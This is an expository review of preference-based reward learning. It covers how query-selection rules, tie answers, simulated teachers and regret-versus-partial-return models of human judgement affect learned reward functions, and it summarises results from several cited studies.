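Disagreement among the reward models ranks these pairs in the same order as information gain does. Choosing pairs by disagreement would never select two identical clips, since every reward model gives them the same total reward. It can still select near-ties, as Mu and colleagues showed.

Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that reaches for a plate at a speed between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal may make the robot ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, because that question splits the possible speeds in half, but nobody could see the difference. The method had worked in earlier studies only because the search usually got stuck at another query before reaching the pair of identical clips.

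An "About Equal" answer reduces the problem, but volume removal still rates identical clips highly. With the team's setting, these clips tie 46% of the time, which lowers their score to 0.64, just below the maximum of 0.67 with three possible answers.

### Testing information gain with simulated and real users

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks: a simple mathematical system, a driving task, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm reaching past obstacles. They drew 100 random reward functions for each task. The software picked from 500,000 ready-made queries, and they measured how closely the weights of its candidate reward functions matched the true weights in direction. Learning was faster with information gain on every task, with or without the "About Equal" key, and the key also helped.

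The "About Equal" key could help by reducing wrong answers or by providing information through ties. To separate these effects, the team reran the simulations with the key available to every user and had the learner either use the "About Equal" answers or ignore them. Using them improved learning on the driving, tossing and Fetch tasks under both query rules, but made very little difference on the mathematical system.

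This is one of the cleanest tests of whether a tie is worth keeping, because the learner that ignored ties still modeled the other answers correctly. But the simulated users answered exactly according to the model the learner assumed. The team relaxed this slightly by giving each user a different threshold, unknown to the learner, and queries with the key still outperformed those without it.

Fifteen people then tried the two query rules on the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 tried them on a real Fetch robot. Each person first ranked the features in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. They answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced each question.

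After every question, participants rated on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose. They found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. On the driving and tossing tasks, they also reported fewer pairs that they could not tell apart, a statistically significant difference, and at the end they preferred the behaviour that the robot had learned through information gain.

The study supports asking easier questions. It had no tie key, so it doesn't show whether real people's ties would have helped the robot as the simulated ones did.

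The team also used information to decide when to stop. They gave each query a penalty, for instance for the time it takes, and ended the session when no query would provide enough information to outweigh its penalty. The time needed to compute a query matters too. In the 2020 study, the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each query with volume removal, and several participants complained.

The 2019 paper's proof that this stopping rule is optimal assumes that all later questions are fixed in advance. A robot that chooses each question after hearing the last answer can sometimes gain more from two questions than the gain from the best single question would suggest, so the rule may stop too early. The 2020 paper acknowledges that always picking the most informative next question is not guaranteed to come close to the best sequence, although the 2019 paper had offered such a guarantee.

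### Perfect ties in B-Pref

Most tests of ties in reinforcement learning use the simulated teachers that Lee and colleagues built for B-Pref. Each one differs from a perfect teacher in a single way.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher true total |
| Stoc | Chooses by the Bradley–Terry probability |
| Mistake | Answers like the Oracle, then flips 10% of the answers |
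| Skip | Discards a pair if even the better clip's total is below a threshold |
| Equal | Reports a tie if the two totals differ by less than a threshold |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it |

Lee and colleagues used PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method to train agents on two walking tasks, Walker and Quadruped, and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs for each setting. They compared each agent's return with that of an agent trained on the true reward.

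Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers, and often badly with Mistake and Stoc. Flipping 10% of the answers lowers the maximum information in a binary label from 1 bit to 0.53 bits. The damage can be worse than that, because the ordinary loss treats every wrong label as correct. Label smoothing helped only marginally.

On Quadruped, the harder walking task, the Equal and Skip teachers trained better agents than the Oracle did. Equal's answers can carry up to 1.58 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for the Oracle's, which could explain its result. Skip sometimes gives no label, so more information per answer can't explain why it also did better. Both teachers remove some of the Oracle's binary labels, and the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the predicted rewards of two clips apart just as hard when the true gap is tiny as when it is large. Removing labels for nearly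 equal clips may therefore have helped in itself.

A tie from the Equal teacher is more informative than a human tie because the teacher adds up the true rewards exactly, so it never reports a tie by mistake or misses one. If it answered the queries in the worked example, with any threshold below 3, each answer would carry the full 1.58 bits instead of 0.64. The teacher also labels two clips that look nothing alike as tied if their totals match, whereas a person might prefer one or be unable to compare them.

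The threshold also changes, because it is a tenth of what the current agent earns on average over the length of a clip. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and a clip 50. When the agent earns 100 per episode, the teacher ties clips whose totals differ by less than 0.5. When it earns 900, the cut-off is 4.5. The teacher therefore ignores larger differences as the agent improves, while a person's eyesight stays the same and their grasp of the task probably gets better.

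### More ties, better agents

Lee and colleagues also compared ways of choosing queries on Quadruped, with a budget of 2,000 queries to the Equal teacher. Disagreement and entropy sampling produced more ties than random choice or a rule that spreads queries over many kinds of behaviour, but led to better agents. The share of ties is therefore a poor measure of how much labelling effort a team has wasted.

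This result may not carry over to people. An error-free teacher judges near-ties as reliably as any other pair, so there is no teacher uncertainty to subtract and a query's value is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. Query-selection rules that do well in such a simulation can therefore send people the pairs they find hardest. *S-EPOA* and *CLARIFY*, both by Mu and colleagues, and DAPPER, by Kadokawa and colleagues, were built to avoid such pairs.

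Experiments with error-free labels don't confirm the theoretical advantage of information gain over disagreement. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) introduced OPRL, which picks clips from recorded behaviour, and compared the two rules on five tasks where a good reward matters. In the table, 100 is the score of an agent trained on the true reward and 0 is the score of a random agent.

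| Task | Random pairs | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 | 89 |
| Medium maze | 72 | 86 | 71 |
| Running cheetah | 96 | 114 | 101 |
| Merging traffic | 110 | 89 | 92 |
| Kitchen robot | 80 | 105 | 159 |

Each task had only three runs, so only the larger differences mean much. Information gain subtracts an uncertainty that an error-free teacher doesn't have, which may have steered selection away from useful close pairs.

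The same paper reports that on several popular datasets of recorded behaviour, an agent trained on a constant reward did about as well as one trained on the true reward. On one Hopper dataset, the agent trained on the constant reward scored 1,193 and the one trained on the true reward scored 1,152. This problem affects many studies of labels, because a high return on such a task is weak evidence that the labels taught the reward model much.

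Some bits of information about the reward are also more useful to the agent than others. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) favours pairs that combine high predicted reward with high uncertainty, so the labels concern behaviour that the agent might adopt. Turning this rule off lowered average success on ten robot-arm tasks from 76.1% to 69.3%. With entropy sampling, average success on a door-opening task was 0.1%. The labels were again simulated and binary.

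### Keeping and dropping ties on the same data

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced a separate loss for ties in *Multi-Type Preference Learning*. It is the squared difference between the reward model's outputs for the two clips. Their method, MTPL, adds this loss, with a weight of 0.05 or less, to the usual preference loss, which has a weight of 1. They applied MTPL to four existing methods and tested each on ten simulated tasks with B-Pref's Equal teacher. The average score was higher with MTPL in all 40 comparisons. The table shows PEBBLE's results on the two tasks with the fewest preferences and the two with the fewest ties.

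| Task | Ties among the labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with MTPL | Agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a ball to a target | over 95% | 1 | 677 | 897 |
| Hopping on one leg | over 73% | 0.2 | 20 | 254 |
| Second-fewest ties | 11% | 454 | 559 | 936 |
| Fewest ties | 5% | 922 | 953 | 969 |

The ball task shows how much ties can matter when an agent performs so poorly that almost all comparisons are ties. If the original methods dropped ties, MTPL's gain shows that ties contain useful information. If they labelled ties 0.5, they already used that information, and the gain comes from MTPL's new weighting. MTPL averages ties and preferences separately, so a few preferences keep their full influence among hundreds of ties. In a single cross-entropy average, they would make up under 5% of the terms.

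The smaller gains on the other tasks are less certain because the scores varied widely across the five runs and the team used different tie weights for different methods and tasks.

Work on human ties mostly compares a tie-aware loss with plain Bradley–Terry, but a tie-aware loss can also give ties the wrong weight. In *Reward Lightning*, Cheng and colleagues fixed the tie parameter $\theta$ at 5 for their video reward model, which implies that equally good videos tie 67% of the time. If their annotators tied such videos less often, each tie was stronger evidence of equality than the model assumed.

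*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* counts the ties in the same Chatbot Arena votes in three ways. It calculates how many judgements would give a 90% chance of detecting the better language model in a closely matched pair, the one at the tenth percentile.

| Treatment of ties | Estimated margin | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.133 | 186 |
| Half a vote to each side | 0.105 | 300 |
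| Counted against one side | 0.093 | 385 |

They conclude that dropping ties gives a best-case estimate, but the jump from 186 to 300 is probably too large. All three figures follow the same inverse-square rule, which treats every vote as a win or a loss, and a tie counted as half a vote adds less variance than either. The drop in the margin from 0.133 to 0.105 suggests that about 21% of the votes were ties. In that case roughly 236 votes would be enough, including 186 wins and losses. The ties would then give no information about which side is better, just as a tie in the earlier example with gaps of 1 could not show which clip was ahead.

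Ties help show how much better one option is than the other. In the same votes, the tie rate fell as the margin between two language models grew (correlation −0.575). A reward model must estimate the size of the gap as well as its sign, because the agent trains on the reward values.

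## Whether people judge a clip by its summed reward

Every treatment of ties so far assumes that a label depends on the difference in partial return, the sum of the rewards inside a clip. A tie then means that the two clips collected about the same reward. But someone watching a robot can also see how well it did given its starting position and where it ended up. If these influence the answer, the label is evidence about something other than the sum, and the reward model can learn the wrong rewards.

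### Judging a clip by its regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge the quality of the decisions in a clip. Their measure is regret, the amount of reward the agent gave up during the clip compared with the best possible behaviour. Write $V^*(s)$ for the value of a state $s$, meaning the total reward an agent would collect from there if it always made the best choice. If actions have predictable effects, the regret of a clip that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_k$ is

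$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \bigl[R(\sigma) + V^*(s_k)\bigr],$$

where $R(\sigma)$ is the clip's partial return under the true reward. The bracket adds what the agent collected to the most it could still collect. A clip in which every action was the best available has zero regret, and any other clip has more. The Bradley–Terry rule stays the same, except that $\Delta$ is now the second clip's regret minus the first's.

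Partial return and regret rank two clips the same way when both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, which short clips rarely do. In one of Knox and colleagues' examples, each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. The agent moves toward the goal in one two-step clip and away from it in another. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so they tie on that measure. Their regrets are 0 and 4, because the agent in the second clip needs two more steps to undo the two it took, and each of those four steps has a reward of −1. Most people would probably prefer the first clip.

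A simulated teacher that sums the true rewards labels two clips as tied if the agent scores in neither, even if it is about to score in one. A person who noticed this would choose that clip, so simulated tie rates on tasks with rare rewards, such as the 95% on the ball task, probably overstate how often people would see no difference.

### One tie, two lessons

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point of reward for each step and gains 50 for the step that reaches its destination. In two three-step clips, the van takes the shortest route. It starts three steps away in clip A and arrives, while in clip B it starts ten steps away and still has seven to go.

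| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Most the van could earn from the start | 48 | 41 |
| Partial return | 48 | −3 |
| Most it could still earn at the end | 0 | 44 |
| Regret | 0 | 0 |

A teacher who judges only the driving calls this a tie, but the partial returns differ by 51. If the reward model already had the true rewards, the half-half loss on this label would be 25.5, and its slope would be 0.5, the maximum. Training would lower the rewards in clip A and raise those in clip B until the sums matched. If the ordinary steps in both clips have the same reward, the arrival step would then have no more reward than any other step. A Rao–Kupper tie would push the sums together twice as strongly. Discarding the tie would avoid this error.

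The tie is still correct about the driving, because the van made no mistakes in either clip.

### What people did in the delivery study

Knox and colleagues tested the two accounts on a similar task. They taught 143 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk to drive a van around a ten-by-ten grid, with rewards described as dollars. Each step cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, a coin added $1, a roadblock cost $1, hitting a sheep cost $50, and arriving earned $50. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips and could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell".

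The team excluded 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and 35 who preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 usable labels. The team then measured how well each account predicted these labels, using the true rewards multiplied by a fitted constant.

| Account of the labels | Average loss on held-out labels |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
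| Regret | 0.573 |
| Start value, partial return and end value, with fitted weights | 0.548 |

Regret predicted the answers better than partial return did, but neither predicted them very well. Regret's loss of 0.573 means that it typically gave a person's answer a probability of 56%, compared with 54% for partial return. The "same" answers raise the last three figures in the table, because each one counts as half a choice for each clip and so has a loss of at least 0.69. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people also tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects improved more. Adding a fitted lapse rate did not improve any of the three accounts, but the team had already removed the least careful participants.

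In the last row of the table, the fitted weights relative to a weight of 1 for partial return are 0.94 for the value of the clip's last state and −0.53 for the value of its first. Judging purely by regret would give 1 and −1, and judging purely by partial return would give 0 and 0. People therefore cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about what it collected, but they adjusted for an easy start only about half as much as regret requires.

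In the earlier example, the unscaled weights give a gap of 2.0 in favour of clip A, so about 88% of the time people would choose the van that arrives. They would therefore call that pair a tie less often than regret alone would predict. But partial return alone, with the same fitted weight, would give a gap of 17, so a reward model that sums rewards would still greatly overestimate the strength of the preference.

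The study's results favour regret partly because of its design. The team chose many pairs for which the two accounts predict different preferences, and in a task with one large reward at the end, a clip's last state matters a great deal. In a task such as running fast, the reward arrives at every step, so the two accounts' predictions probably differ less.

### What regret labels can teach

Knox and colleagues also asked which kind of label would be more useful if people could supply either. They proved that unlimited regret-based labels always reveal which policies are best, even if the teacher never makes a mistake. The clips with the least regret are exactly those in which every action was optimal, so the ranking identifies the best actions.

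Even error-free labels based on partial return may not reveal which action is better on average. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. A teacher who compares partial returns ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss last, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10.

A teacher who judges by regret prefers both gamble clips to the safe one when the prize is 11. This teacher also calls the winning and losing clips a tie, because the decision was the same in both. Few people would answer this way unless told to judge the decision. Regret is therefore a more plausible account of people's answers in predictable tasks than in games of chance.

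The team also trained agents on 100 simulated delivery maps, with each account learning from labels generated by its own rule. With 30 labels, regret led to near-optimal behaviour on 83 maps and partial return on 73. With 3,000 labels, those numbers rose to 96 and 91. On the human labels, regret did better with training sets of about 18 to 90 labels, and both accounts always reached near-optimal behaviour with about 180 or more.

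Agents trained with partial return on only the first batch of human labels did worse than random agents. The team therefore collected a second batch, which included pairs where only one clip ended the episode and pairs where the clips ended at different times. These pairs help determine the reward's constant offset, which can't be learned from comparisons of equally long clips.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

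Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, asked what happens when people judge by regret but a team fits the usual summed-reward model. The optimal advantage $A^*(s,a)$ of an action is the total reward an agent can expect after taking it, minus what it could expect after the best action. It is 0 for the best action in any state and negative for the others. A clip's regret is minus the sum of its advantages, so the gap in the Bradley–Terry rule becomes

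$$\Delta = \sum_{t} A^*(s^1_t,a^1_t) - \sum_{t} A^*(s^2_t,a^2_t).$$

This is the usual reward gap with advantages in place of rewards. The network, loss and training are the same, but the learned function estimates the optimal advantage. In the delivery example, every step along the shortest route gets 0, including the last, and a step directly away gets −2.

If the advantage estimate is exact, using it as the reward doesn't change which actions are optimal. No action earns more than 0, so the best an agent can do is earn 0 at every step by taking optimal actions. Learning can also be faster, because each mistake lowers the agent's reward immediately instead of only delaying a later reward. In simulations, an agent learned faster from the estimated advantages than from the true reward.

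The learned reward can change which route is best when the best action in some state gets a reward other than 0. Suppose the fit adds 1.5 to every step. The van then earns 1.5 for a step towards the destination and −0.5 for a step away, so each trip back and forth earns 1. If the episode ends on arrival, the van maximizes its reward by never arriving. If the fit adds 0.5 instead, each round trip earns −1 and the van still takes the shortest route.

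Knox and colleagues found that the best total available from such a loop predicts the failures. If the total is positive, the agent avoids ending the episode. If it is negative, the agent tries to end the episode, which is harmful in tasks where it should keep going. In 1,080 simulated runs on small grids, they compared agents trained on the estimate as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest estimated advantage. The two differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the loop total correctly predicted which did better. All the labels came from a simulated teacher that judged by regret.

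To partly fix this, the team let clips continue after the episode ended, with a reward of 0 for every extra step. This moved the best number in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Christiano and colleagues had avoided much of the problem in 2017 by removing early endings. Without early endings, adding the same offset to every step is harmless.

Ties may also help if people judge by regret. A tie between two faultless clips from different parts of the task then trains the model to give the best actions in both places the same total. This directly counters errors that vary from state to state, which a common offset cannot explain. The tie in the delivery example, though false as a label about reward, is therefore useful when the model is learning an advantage function. This follows from the mathematics, but it would take an experiment to show how much it matters.

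An advantage function also depends on the environment in a way that a reward does not. If a road closes, the van still earns 50 for arriving, but the old advantages would penalise the detour it now needs to take.

### Looking beyond the end of the clip

Judging clips by regret requires people to know the best possible behaviour, which is difficult in a complicated task. *SP3O*, a 2026 method that trains a policy without a reward model, assumes people make an easier judgement, adding up the rewards in the clip and guessing what the agent they are watching would receive afterwards. For example, an agent might keep the same average distance from its goal in two clips but approach it in one and retreat in the other. If the reward depends only on distance, the summed rewards are equal, but a person who imagines the next few seconds prefers the approach.

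The guess also affects how long a clip should be. With a discount factor $\gamma$, which reduces the weight of each later step, the method's error for clips of $L$ steps is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Here $N$ is the number of steps the person can watch per update and $\nu$ is the largest possible error in the guess. With $\gamma=0.99$, 96% of that error remains after a five-step clip and 61% after a 50-step clip. Longer clips leave less to guess, but the person gets through fewer of them. In a simulated running task, the best length rose as the viewing budget grew.

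*SP3O* was tested only with simulated teachers. For the robots, these teachers used the reward the agent actually earned after the clip, so the results don't measure how well people can guess that reward. The method also gets little from ties. It asks for 50 answers to each pair and converts the share of wins into an estimated gap, which multiplies that pair's part of the policy update. An even split gives a gap of 0, so the pair adds nothing to the update.

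People may also imagine a less capable agent than the optimal one in the regret formula. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one. They replace the best possible policy in the regret formula with the policy that the person believes the agent will follow. In their human study, changing what people believed about the agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. In their simulations, labellers who assumed a perfect agent often produced worse policies than labellers with more realistic expectations.

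All these accounts give the end of a clip extra importance, but for different reasons. B-Pref's myopic teacher gives later rewards more weight, as if the person had half forgotten the earlier ones. The delivery study instead measured the value of the position in which the clip ends, and the weight of 0.94 on that value is no higher than regret allows. A person who cares about the agent's prospects could easily look forgetful to a researcher who compares the labels only with summed rewards. To tell forgetful people from those who judge by prospects, a researcher could have them compare clips that earn the same rewards in a different order and end in the same state. Of these two groups, only the forgetful people would favour the clip with the later rewards.

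### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

A team can try to change how people answer instead of changing the model to fit them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* used the delivery task to compare people steered towards partial return or regret with a control group.

| What the researchers changed | People in each group | Answers moved towards partial return | Answers moved towards regret |
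|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it on the delivery task, then collected labels on a different task | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change |

Displaying the numbers worked even though the researchers never told people to use them. Displaying them requires the true reward, so the method is mainly a proof of concept. However, the volunteers in the *Residual Reward Models* study saw the same kind of number when they could not decide.

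People taught to calculate partial return gave labels that fitted the partial-return model much better, but the agents trained on those labels did comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to information that partial return leaves out of the labels. On the second task, people taught to calculate regret found it harder to concentrate, which may be why the teaching did not carry over. Even on that task, the untrained control group's answers fitted regret better than the trained group's answers fitted partial return.

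Rewording the question is the easiest change. The researchers asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" and asked other groups which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making". In a version of the task with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, they also asked one group which path they would prefer "to start with", hoping that people would count both the reward and the final position, including any luck. Instead, the answers moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck. With only nine or ten people in each group, these wording effects are suggestive at best.

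The 2017 instructions told contractors to choose the clip in which better things happened and to judge only what they saw, which resembles the question about immediate outcomes. But the rules about deaths in games and about Hopper's height brought in the agent's prospects, since an agent that dies loses future points and a Hopper that is higher off the ground can probably keep hopping. The 2017 labels therefore probably reflected both outcomes and prospects, and Christiano and colleagues did not test other instructions to see how much the wording mattered.

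### Why partial return survives

Most methods still use partial return, the sum of the rewards in a clip. Gao and colleagues described it as the usual choice in 2025, and *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) fits its reward model to the same kind of sum, with later rewards discounted.

People use the partial return mainly because it is simple. Computing it takes one pass through the reward network and an addition. Computing regret requires the best possible behaviour under the current reward estimate, which changes with every training step. For their ten-by-ten grid, Knox and colleagues approximated this behaviour with policies prepared in advance for 70 other reward functions. Even though their reward was only a weighted sum of six features, the loss fluctuated so much that they kept the best version from the whole run. Preparing such policies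 for a walking robot and a neural-network reward would be much harder. Contrastive preference learning, which Joey Hejna and colleagues derived from the regret account in 2023, avoids the problem by training a policy directly on the labels, but it doesn't produce a reward model.

Fitting rewards under the partial-return assumption has also produced good agents, starting with the 2017 backflip. That is a good reason to keep using the procedure but weak evidence about how people judge clips, because the procedure also works when people judge by regret. The 2023 analysis suggests that it will keep working as long as episodes have a fixed length and the agent stays in the environment the labelled clips came from. A team has more reason to find out how its labellers judged clips if it wants to use the learned reward function in a new environment or interpret its outputs as what people value.
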